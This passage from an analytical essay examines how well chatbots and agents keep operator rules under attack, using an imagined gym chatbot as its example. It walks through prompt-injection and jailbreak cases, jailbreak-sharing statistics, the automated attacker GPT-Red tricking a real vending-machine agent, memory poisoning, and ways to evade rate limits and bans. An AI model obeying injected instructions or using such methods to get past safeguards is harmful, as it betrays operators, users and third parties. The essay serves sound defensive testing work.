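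But the senders had little chance to learn. According to the challenge's page, hackmyclaw (2026), the agent read its email every three hours and was told not to reply without human approval. Competitors on the Arena, by contrast, saw the agent's response at once, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could read the conversation leading up to it.

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the first 4,000 emails as mostly one-shot attempts. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, which left almost no time to learn from any of them. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous, and would have the agent answer every message if that were affordable.

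The attempts were also not independent, because earlier attacks made the agent more cautious about later ones. After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails that looked like prompt injections. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Somebody who emailed a similar agent on a quiet day might find it less cautious.

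The challenge is good evidence that a strong model with a few clear rules can withstand the first guesses of a large crowd. Many operators face mostly that kind of attacker, so the result is useful to them. It is much weaker evidence that the model can withstand skilled people who can read replies and keep trying. Willison takes a similar view and still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

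It also couldn't measure copied success, because there was no success to copy.

### From discovery to patch

A simple model of how a technique spreads has four stages. Somebody discovers it, somebody publishes it, others copy it, and the operator or the model's developer patches the weakness. Let $P$ be the chance that anyone discovers the technique, $c$ the number of people who copy it each day, $r$ the chance that a copy works, and $T$ the number of days between publication and the patch. If the discoverer publishes at once, the expected number of successes is roughly

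$$P\,(1+r\,c\,T)$$

Suppose 1,000 gym members want a second guest pass, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to get one. If their chances are independent, the probability $P$ that at least one succeeds is 63%. Without sharing, the gym would lose one pass on average. Now suppose the first person to succeed posts the message that worked in the members' group chat. Each day 40 people try it, it works 60% of the time, and the gym closes the hole after five days. The expected loss is then about 77 passes, even though no member has become better at attacking chatbots.

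An adherence score helps estimate $P$ only if the testers resemble the people who will attack. It provides almost no information about $c$ or $T$, which depend on the audience and on how quickly the operator notices.

Researchers have measured $r$ by resending successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that at least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. Jain and colleagues found a broadly similar rate, 67%, when they replayed whole sequences of messages.

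People who copy attacks can also try several published ones without inventing any. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* includes a test of 4,700 attacks selected from its competition. One attack per forbidden behaviour broke a model's rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure approached 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the competition.

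Some templates need only small changes to suit a new target. One from the same competition has a blank for the forbidden request, and it worked on 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A trick that members of one gym share could therefore soon be used against other businesses' chatbots.

### How techniques circulate and how long they last

The most detailed measurements of sharing come from ChatGPT's first year. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traces 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 user accounts posted on Reddit, Discord and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. About 79% of those accounts shared jailbreaks only once. Only 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific user shared 36 prompts across three Discord servers and adapted their methods from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

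The researchers sorted the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. Most families had fewer than nine prompts, and these involved an average of two accounts over 42 days. The 11 larger families involved an average of 24 accounts over 208 days.

The researchers suggest that effective prompts spread further and inspire more variants. This is plausible, but a larger family of prompts will tend to span a longer period whether or not its prompts work. The figures also measure how long people kept posting versions of an idea, which can be much longer than any one version kept working.

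*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compares successive versions of DAN, a well-known jailbreak that has the model play a character without rules. Older versions succeeded less often, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI blocking patterns it had learned to recognise. The newest version succeeded in all 200 attempts. Attackers kept changing the prompt because a patch can block one version while the underlying technique still works.

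*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) models this turnover using votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people rated jailbreaks. If prompt $i$ has $v_i$ net votes, the model assumes that a novice picks it with probability

$$\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

Experienced users instead favour the prompts whose votes are rising fastest. In the resulting simulation of 2023, one prompt after another dominates for a time. Votes are only a stand-in for real attacks, but if attacks follow the same pattern, most copiers use the same few prompts at any moment. Blocking those prompts would then stop many copiers but few of the people who invent new ones.

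In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other databases for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 15,387 instances, but 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

Not all of this repetition comes from people copying each other. One template appeared on 1,463 pages across just two websites, while another appeared on 1,018 different sites. The search relied on a list of 3,963 known phrases, so it would have missed new wordings and probably overstates how similar the injections are. Many of the injections came from site owners trying to keep AI systems away from their content.

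These instructions had spread widely but rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. People evidently copy attacks without checking them, so an operator who sees the same message many times can't assume that it works.

An old technique can stop working on a new model even if nobody patches it. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that published jailbreak methods generally succeed less often on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. But some prompts still work when the model changes. When Chang and colleagues ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts on twelve small models, 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model.

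The gym's owner could measure all three kinds of success in one test by hiring several testers to work in two stages. First, the testers attack separately, and the owner records how many succeed and whether anyone does. Then they share what they found, and those who failed try the successful messages in new conversations. If two testers out of ten break the guest-pass rule alone and nine can break it with a copied message, the rule is much weaker in public use than the owner would conclude from the 20% success rate in the first stage.

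## Defenders who respond

The gym's two-stage test would measure how well the guest-pass rule held up that week. A month later, the owner may have rewritten the system prompt, cancelled some memberships or switched to a newer model. Most of the attackers described so far worked on a target that didn't change. Their success rates are accurate for that target but can overstate how long the danger lasts once a company starts repairing the weaknesses.

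### Training the attacker and the defender together

In July 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a language model that it trains to attack its other models and keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call its training the largest documented safety training run. The training started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

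Each round of training starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a web search, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defending model, reads the result and revises it. When it submits a final version, a check rejects any attack that alters something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defending model then encounters the attack partway through its task. Both models learn from the outcome, with GPT-Red rewarded if the attack achieves its goal and the defender rewarded if it resists and still finishes the task.

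The attacking model used to train GPT-5-Mini-R had fixed weights. Wallace and colleagues compared training against a fixed attacker with training the attacker and defender together on IH-Challenge tasks. Defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. When the defender learned to resist a method, the attacker's success rate dipped, and the attacker then switched to new methods. On one task, GPT-Red learned to find a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible codes.

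OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), also compares GPT-Red with people. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The scenarios came from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, and OpenAI had not used them to train GPT-Red.

Some of GPT-Red's advantage comes from testing attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting them. GPT-5.5, which didn't have GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test its attacks first. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't consider.

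### Testing GPT-5.6 with the attacker that helped train it

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best commercial model from four months earlier. The table shows GPT-5.6's other results by attack source.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in new environments | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
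| Hidden instructions in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | GPT-Red | Under 23% |
| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | A related OpenAI attacker | About 4% |
| Attacks saved from the competition | People attacking older models | None |

The 23% figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, which gives more than 90% for an older GPT-5 model. The attacks that imitate a model's reasoning had succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The program recorded one success in the last row, but a person checked it and found a grading error.

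Almost all of this evidence comes from GPT-Red or related attackers. That probably includes the sixfold improvement, since five of the six direct-injection benchmarks in the paper use attacks from OpenAI's own attackers (the sixth is Tensor Trust). OpenAI kept the strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of the training, so GPT-5.6 couldn't simply memorise the answers. But it had still trained against the same attacker, and a new one may attack differently.

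The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red could test and revise each attack on GPT-5.6, but it had not been trained against that model. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished GPT-5-Mini-R, the attacker's success rate rose steadily. A similar test of GPT-5.6 would be better evidence than the 0.05% figure of how the model would fare against future attackers.

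The row for human attacks is independent of GPT-Red, but those attacks are a fixed list that people developed on other models. It is good evidence that old attacks stop working, but weak evidence about what the same people could do to GPT-5.6 today. Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on one attempt. They also used hidden instructions, so the comparable figure in the table is "under 4%", not 0.05%.

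The 0.05% is also a rate per attempt, or one success in 2,000 attempts. If every attempt had that chance, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

Other features of the tests make GPT-5.6 look worse than the product customers use. Wallace and colleagues note that their rerun of the competition left out the safeguards that surround the model in a real service. Some recorded failures in their direct-injection tasks are also debatable. In one task, the system prompt banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and asking for an answer in Chinese was enough for the grading program to record a violation.

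GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that build up over several messages. Human testers still find attacks that it misses, according to The Next Web. Automated attackers are known to be weak in long conversations. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that, in tests on harmful requests, humans attacking over several turns had success rates 19% to 65% higher than a group of automated attacks. The models and automated attacks it tested are now old, but operators' rules are also vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, as in the case of the shop assistant that replaced the uninspected sofa.

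### Training on many copies of one attack

A company that trains its model on the attacks it finds needs those attacks to be varied. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by adding defenders with different strengths, so the attacker had to look for each one's weakness.

*PIPETTE* (November 2026) suggests that repetitive attacks also make poor training material. It compares two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks with instructions hidden in tool output. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

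The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate correct actions. They tested every copy with three new attacks on 40 tasks. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for a third collection, from an attacker the researchers designed themselves.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
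|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported this as agents becoming easier to hijack after training on more attacks. But the comparison is between two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training on PISmith's attacks made an agent easier to hijack than it was before training.

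The "three of the four" count also overstates the evidence. Only the first row has a large gap, and with two samples of 40, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. For Llama, PISmith collected 1,783 attacks and RL-Hammer 1,671, so the Llama rows barely test the effect of a larger collection. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the untrained Qwen model.

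The proposed explanation is that an attacker that finds one working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, keeps reusing it. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could earn that reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To check this, the researchers had a language model sort the successful attacks into strategies, then rate how well those strategies explained unseen attacks. The ratings for RL-Hammer and PISmith stopped rising early in the search, although both tools kept adding attacks. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement, and the researchers do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

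Their own attacker earns extra reward for a working attack that the known strategies don't explain. It produced the best defence in every row and collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama. A large collection therefore doesn't weaken the defence if the attacks are varied. A developer who reports training on thousands of successful attacks should also say how many distinct methods those attacks use.

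### Finding and patching attacks

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an assistant that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company repairs the assistant, using an automated attacker to find injections that work on it. In one example, the attacker hid instructions in an email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

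OpenAI trains a new version of the assistant on the attacks that still succeed, and uses those attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around it. After the attacker found a new class of injection, OpenAI gave the retrained version to every Atlas user. The company can use the same process for attacks it sees outside its own testing. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after this update, and it considers it unlikely that prompt injection will ever be fully "solved".

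Patching quickly mostly limits how many people copy an attack. In the earlier example, the gym lost about 77 guest passes in five days to a published trick. If the owner had patched the chatbot after one day, the expected loss would have been about 16. But the owner has to notice the trick first, and a member who tells nobody may keep getting free passes for months. If the chatbot has already leaked the door PIN, patching it is too late unless the owner also changes the PIN.

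The gym can change its system prompt or add a filter, but it depends on the model's developer for retraining. A filter may block only the reported message. Retraining can cover a whole method, as it did with the attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, but it can also leave or create weaknesses that the original search couldn't have found. *PIPETTE*'s attacker targeted only the original model, and the researchers acknowledge that a single round can't reveal problems that appear only in the retrained one.

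### Rate limits, bans and reduced feedback

Operators can also make attacks harder without changing the model, for example by limiting request rates or banning accounts. None of the studies described here measured how much either reduces successful attacks, but the attempt counts in earlier sections allow rough calculations.

A rate limit makes an attack take longer. Suppose the gym allows each member 20 messages a day. If each message has a 0.1% chance of getting the PIN, an attacker would need 690 messages, or 35 days, for an even chance of success. An attack that needs GCG's 256,000 queries would take 35 years. But the median successful search against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries, so the limit would not delay it.

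A ban ends the attempts from one account. Let $p$ be the chance that a message reveals the PIN, and $d$ the chance that a failed message gets the account banned. The account can succeed at once, or it can fail, escape the ban and be back where it started. Its overall chance of success $S$ is therefore

$$S = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

When $d$ is 5% and each message has a 0.1% chance of working, an account succeeds before it is banned 2% of the time, so the attacker would need 51 accounts on average. This is expensive if each account requires a paid gym membership, but almost free if anyone can chat without registering. If the attacker has practised elsewhere and each message has a 5% chance of working, an account succeeds 51% of the time.

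Bans also hit innocent people. Suppose members send 50,000 messages a month and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. The gym would then accuse up to 50 customers every month, including some who had only rephrased a question after a refusal. Human review helps, though it takes staff time. OpenAI uses both automatic and human review in its enforcement against criminal use of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*.

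Defenders can limit what an attacker learns from each attempt by giving less feedback. OpenAI hides the Atlas assistant's full reasoning from outsiders but shows it to its own automated attacker, which gives the company an advantage over outside attackers. Wallace and colleagues measured the value of feedback on IH-Challenge tasks by giving two attackers the same number of queries. The attacker that could read each result before writing its next message succeeded more often than the one that made independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

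The measures work better together. At 20 messages a day, hiding the model's reasoning would lengthen a search for the system prompt from a few days to 50 days, based on Kaneko and Baldwin's rough query counts.

The gym can't hide its chatbot's answers, but it can make refusals less informative. A reply like "I can't help with that" doesn't confirm that a staff door or a PIN exists. But it also makes the chatbot less useful to members, because someone who is locked out won't learn from it that reception can open the door.

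### Whether limits make unlimited tests unrealistic

An operator could object that no real attacker has the unlimited budget that some tests allow. A gym member sending 20 messages a day would need 40 days to use the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed per goal, and the owner might notice the attack or change the system in that time.

OpenAI's test on a real vending machine shows the main weakness of this argument. Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs, runs the machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation that closely resembled it, and could see which tools the simulated agent used. After trying many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent, posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a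 new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still in testing in July.

A message limit on the real agent would have made little difference, because GPT-Red did its trial and error in the simulation. An outsider would usually have to build a rougher copy from guesses, and we can't tell from a test on one vending machine how well that would work. But the gym's short system prompt is easy to imitate, and the attacker may be able to rent the same model directly from its developer. The developer could notice the search for a working attack, though, and ban the account.

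New accounts weaken the objection further. With 50 accounts, the attacker could send 1,000 messages a day under the same limit, enough to finish a 690-message search on the first day. The gym's 5,000 members could together send 100,000 a day without anyone breaking the limit. If they share what they learn, they can search together far faster than any one member could alone, and banning the member who found the trick doesn't stop the others from using it.

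Limits therefore protect best when an attacker needs many replies from the real system and can't easily get another account. They suit a refund rule that depends on a shop's private records fairly well, if each account belongs to a verified customer. They protect the gym's PIN less well, because the attacker can practise elsewhere and needs only one success. For the PIN, an unlimited search on a private copy is a realistic test of whether a working message exists, and the 20-message limit only affects how the attacker delivers it.

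## When breaking a rule affects only the attacker's own session

The gym has good reason to let a tester search a private copy of its chatbot for ways to extract the door PIN. It has much less reason to allow a similar search for ways to break its rule that the chatbot should discuss only the gym. If a member argues with the chatbot for an hour and finally gets a poem about autumn, the only person who sees the poem is the member who wanted it.

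An own-session violation is a broken rule whose effects stay within the conversation of the user who broke it. Willison described a similar case in 2023, in which a user tells a translation app to write a poem about a pirate instead. "Nobody was hurt when that happened," Willison added.

### The case for the fixed score

Operators pay for adaptive tests to learn what a determined attacker can achieve. If an attacker can get only a poem that a free chatbot would have written in seconds, the operator loses nothing and doesn't need to measure the worst case.

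The people who can be harmed are members who ask about class times and get a refusal, or who get a rude answer they did nothing to provoke. They type ordinary messages and rarely try more than a few times, so the average from a fixed test set describes their risk well. On this view, the gym would do better to spend its money on finding mistakes that affect these members than on hiring attackers.

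Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, make a more general version of this argument. They credit safety training with largely stopping chatbots from producing toxic text for unsuspecting users. They call it "silly" to blame a developer for insults that a user tricked a chatbot into producing, since jailbreaks don't happen by accident. They add that an attacker with even a small budget can pay someone to remove the safety training from an open model, so a closed model that resists such attackers prevents little harm.

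For a plain chatbot, they compare safety training to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage and staff can find and block offenders afterwards. But they think software security is the better comparison once a model can read someone's email or documents, and they accept that minor failures can add up. The objection is therefore strong only for some rules.

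### Sorting rules by who bears the loss

The table sorts rules by who would lose if a user broke them. All the examples could appear in the gym's system prompt.

| Who loses | Example of a rule | Is an adaptive test needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Discuss only the gym | No |
| The operator, through running costs | Don't write members' essays | Rarely, because a usage cap limits the loss |
| The operator, through promises | Never offer a discount | Yes, if the chatbot can grant one |
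| The operator, through a leaked prompt | Keep the supplier's prices secret | Yes, unless the operator can remove the secret |
| The operator, through reputation | Don't insult anyone | A short one |
| The user the rule protects | Give no crash diets to under-18s | Yes, with persistent but ordinary users |
| Third parties, through their data | Reveal no other member's bookings | Yes |
| Third parties, through dangerous information | Don't explain how to make a weapon | Yes, mainly by the model's developer |
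| Third parties, through tools | Cancel only the current member's bookings | Yes |

Running costs can move a rule from one row to another. Suppose each reply costs the gym one cent. A member who gets 60 poems in an hour costs 60 cents, which is close to nothing. If 10,000 people learn to use the chatbot as a free writing assistant and each gets 20 replies a day, the gym pays $2,000 a day. A daily limit on messages would solve this more cheaply than training the chatbot to resist every request for a poem.

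Rules that protect users are the hardest case for the objection, because the person who breaks the rule is also the one who gets hurt. A 15-year-old who persuades the chatbot to write a crash diet affects only their own session, as does someone in crisis who talks the chatbot out of its rule against discussing methods of self-harm. These users chose to persist, but the operator wrote the rules because some people need protection from such choices.

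An adaptive test of these rules should imitate the people the rules protect. A teenager may well claim to be 19, rephrase the request five times or copy a message from a friend, but is unlikely to run a search program on an open model. A person in distress may return to the same subject throughout a long conversation. Testers should play persistent, ordinary users over many turns, and check that the chatbot still helps those who ask for something safe.

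Third parties can be harmed even when the forbidden text appears only to the attacker. If the chatbot tells one member when another will be at the gym, the first member can use that information outside the conversation. Similarly, anyone who gets the door PIN can enter the staff room. Nasr and colleagues point out that the content attackers seek through jailbreaks usually harms the public rather than a specific user.

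A few kinds of content are unacceptable whatever the user does next. *AI safety is not a model property* gives AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an example and says it is important to train models to refuse requests for such content.

### What bug bounties pay for

Technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. A bounty's scope states which reports qualify for payment, so the companies have had to decide in writing how to treat violations that affect only the attacker's own session.

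Microsoft (2023) excluded attacks whose potential impact was "limited to the attacker themselves", such as a manipulated reply that nobody else sees. Two months later, Google (2023) published a similar exclusion. Current or recent terms keep the same distinction:

- Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which Microsoft last revised in April 2026, excludes injections "that do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". Microsoft uses the same exclusion for the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot.
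- Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a version from March 2025, exclude "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session", with jailbreaks as the example.
- OpenAI (2026) states that "jailbreaks are out of scope for this program". It also excludes ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to use rude language.

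Google moved reports of AI bugs to a separate programme in October 2025. The new programme also excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But it pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, so the exclusion seems to cover only injections that affect what a model writes.

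All three companies therefore treat harm to another user as a security problem, but not most violations that affect only the attacker's own session. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* gives a reason to worry more about indirect injections than about jailbreaks: indirect injections can give outsiders access to privileged information.

Excluding a violation from a bounty does not mean a company considers it harmless. Google told researchers that a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked them to use the reporting tools inside its products. Microsoft has a separate list of harmful content that it may investigate, including weapons and self-harm. OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for jailbreaks that concern biological risks. It also considers flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" case by case, and these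 could include violations of some rules that protect the user.

The companies also consider whether the attacker could get the same thing elsewhere. Microsoft's category for chemical, biological and nuclear content covers information "not readily available publicly". Google's 2025 rules exclude harmful answers that are already online, and OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. These criteria partly answer the point that attackers can use an open model instead. A closed model's safeguards matter most when it can do something harmful that the open one can't.

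Bounty terms are a poor guide for an operator, because the companies wrote them to protect their own users and property. OpenAI pays for replies that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning, even though these may appear only in the researcher's session. Microsoft's Copilot programme excludes vulnerabilities in applications that users create. If a member tricked the gym's chatbot out of 50 guest passes, the gym would bear the loss, and neither programme has a category for it.

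The companies also disagree about leaked system prompts. Microsoft's severity guide states that extracting one is "not considered to be a vulnerability". Google's 2025 rules accept reports of leaked prompts that contain sensitive information. A report exposing the gym's PIN would therefore qualify under Google's rules but not under Microsoft's. Microsoft's position makes sense if operators treat the system prompt as public, which the gym did not do.

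OpenAI's threshold for indirect injections is also too high to serve as a safety standard. A report qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. An injection that works 5% of the time would not qualify, but it would hijack about 50 agents if an attacker hid it in emails to 1,000 people whose agents read them.

### Ways that effects leave the session

Defenders of adaptive testing reply that few violations stay in one session, since users can, for example, publish what the chatbot wrote. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear on command, though the swearing need not have hurt any other customer. The Economist called the incident "annoying rather than costly", in a passage that Willison quotes in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*.

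The case supports adaptive testing less than it may seem to, because the customers apparently got the foul language just by asking for it. A fixed list with a few blunt requests would probably have found the problem. If a user needs an hour of trickery to get one swear word, people who read the whole conversation may blame the user. Someone who only wants to embarrass the company can also fake a screenshot, which testing can't prevent. A few people spending an afternoon trying to break a rule about tone should be enough to check it, unless the forbidden content is so offensive that no context would excuse it.

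Copying a violation increases any loss it causes but can't make a harmless violation harmful. If 1,000 members copy the trick for getting a poem, the gym pays a slightly higher bill. If they copy a trick for getting an extra guest pass, the gym loses 1,000 passes. The loss per copy therefore matters as much as how quickly a trick spreads.

The gym has a stronger legal reason to test whether its chatbot makes promises than whether it writes poems. If a member asks an ordinary question about refunds and cancels a contract because the chatbot answers wrongly, the gym may have to honour the answer. A member who spent an hour tricking the chatbot into promising free membership would have a harder time showing that they believed the offer. The greater legal risk probably comes from ordinary users, and a fixed test with realistic refund questions is a good way to look for it. Rules against dangerous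 advice are different, because the advice may badly hurt a user even if they tricked the chatbot into giving it.

The strongest reply is that a chatbot with tools can act outside the conversation. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a simple prompt injection that got an agent built with Microsoft's no-code software to leak credit-card data and book a trip for $0. The leak would harm customers, and the free trip would harm the operator. In OpenAI's vending-machine test, the agent cancelled another customer's order, so that conversation also affected someone who wasn't in it.

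Memory can also carry effects into later sessions. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the assistant receives hidden text meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source, which could bias later answers about health or money. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

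In those cases, the effects stay with the person who clicked. They spread further if the agent uses one memory for many people. This happened in the public email challenge, where early attacks had a protective effect by making the agent more suspicious of later senders. But if the gym's chatbot kept shared notes, a member could try to plant a false note about the guest-pass limit, and every later visitor might then get the wrong answer.

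Operators can reduce some of this risk without making the model more resistant to attacks. The gym's booking system can block a second guest pass in the same month, even if the chatbot requests one. Willison similarly advises developers to assume that an attack will succeed and to limit the damage it can do. Testers still need to attack the complete system, because they may find an action that nobody thought to restrict.

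### When a harmless trick reveals a harmful one

A method that gets the gym's chatbot to write a poem might also get it to reveal the PIN, just as one template in Gray Swan's 2025 competition worked for many different forbidden requests. If the method works by making the chatbot treat the member as its operator, it may override every rule in the system prompt.

Research in one's own session can also uncover a flaw that puts other people at risk. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot that let an attacker run a prompt in someone else's Copilot when that person clicked a link. The attack relied on an undocumented setting in the link's address. According to the United Nations University, questioning Copilot in one's own session exposed this setting. Varonis reported the vulnerabilities in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on August 18, 2026. Varonis saw no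 evidence that anyone had used them in a real attack.

Despite these examples, a broken topic rule doesn't necessarily put secrets at risk. A model can resist harmful instructions much better than harmless ones, as GLM 5 did in IH-Benchmark. An operator who treated every off-topic reply, such as an unwanted poem, as a security breach would get many false alarms.

When someone finds a way to get a poem, the gym can have a tester try the same method on the PIN and guest-pass rules. If it works there, the gym has a serious problem. If 50 attempts with small variations all fail, the gym has some evidence that the weakness is confined to the topic rule, though another method might still get the PIN.

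### The cost of hardening every rule

An operator could avoid this sorting by making the chatbot resist every kind of rule-breaking, but stricter defences also reject legitimate requests. Willison's explanation is that language models are "gullible" and need to stay that way, because they are useful only if they follow instructions.

Defending against these attacks can make a model much less useful. When Guo and colleagues left harmless requests that resemble attacks out of the training data, the model gained a little robustness but lost much more helpfulness. The PIGuard detector nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks an assistant completed.

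A rough calculation can show whether hardening a rule is worthwhile. Let $v$ be the number of violations it prevents each month and $L$ the loss from each one. Let $N$ be the number of harmless messages, $f$ the share of them that the stricter chatbot wrongly refuses, and $c$ the cost of each wrong refusal. Hardening pays off only if

$$vL > Nfc$$

Suppose the gym's members send 50,000 harmless messages a month and a stricter topic filter wrongly refuses 2.4% of them, or 1,200 messages. (Kariyappa and Suh's input monitor gave GPT-5.3 unnecessary warnings at this rate, though a warning need not lead to a refusal.) If the filter also prevented 30 poems, it would be worthwhile only if each poem harmed the gym more than 40 times as much as a wrong refusal, which is hard to believe.

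For the PIN, by contrast, a filter aimed only at requests about doors and codes might wrongly refuse 0.1% of messages, or 50 a month. Preventing a single leak would justify those refusals if the leak did more harm than all 50, which it easily could if a stranger got into the staff room. A strict defence is reasonable for this rule because it affects few other conversations.

When a rule protects users, both breaking it and applying it too strictly can do serious harm. A chatbot that refuses whenever a teenager mentions dieting may withhold sensible advice from someone who needs it, and one that ends the conversation whenever a user mentions self-harm could leave that person without help. Before deciding that a stricter chatbot is safer, an operator should check both how often it breaks these rules and how often it applies them when it shouldn't.

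Willison argues that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That standard makes sense for protecting the PIN and other members' data. For the topic rule, 99% adherence would be excellent, and the gym should worry more about how many ordinary questions the chatbot refuses.

### A test for any rule

To decide how to test a rule, an operator can imagine that the most persistent user has already broken it and has posted the whole conversation online, with the method that worked. The operator then asks:

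1. Who has lost something? Include the user who broke the rule if it exists to protect them, and anyone affected through a tool or a shared memory. If nobody has lost anything, a fixed test set is enough.
2. How large would the loss be if everyone who saw the post copied the method before the operator noticed?
3. Can the operator undo the loss? If it is small and reversible, a fixed test with monitoring and a usage limit will usually do. If one success could cause serious or permanent harm, the rule needs an adaptive test.
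4. Can ordinary software enforce the rule, so that it holds whatever the model writes?

The first question is enough for the gym's topic rule. The loss from extra guest passes could grow quickly, but the booking system can enforce the limit, and a tester can then check for ways around it. The rule on crash diets needs testers who behave like determined teenagers, because the gym can't undo the harm and no simple program can recognise every dangerous diet.

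The PIN fails the test at the third question, since one reader of the post could open the door before the gym changes the code. On the fourth question, the chatbot doesn't need to know the PIN to answer members' questions, so the gym can simply delete it from the system prompt, and then no message can extract it.

The answers can change when the product changes. Breaking the topic rule is harmless while the chatbot can only write replies. If the gym later lets it email members, the person who got it to write a poem could try to have the poem sent to all 5,000 of them. The rule would then need an adaptive test before the email feature goes live.

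## From a laboratory score to a deployed chatbot

Tests of the gym's rules produce percentages, but the owner has to plan for a number of violations. A 3% failure rate could mean one violation a year or hundreds a day. To estimate the number, the owner has to combine the test scores with information about who uses the chatbot and how they behave.

### Three sources of violations

Violations come from ordinary users who run into a rule by accident, from individual attackers, and from people who copy a published attack. The expected number in a month is

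$$\underbrace{N\,q\,f}_{\text{ordinary conflicts}} \;+\; \underbrace{A\,s}_{\text{individual attacks}} \;+\; \underbrace{c\,T\,r}_{\text{copied attacks}}$$

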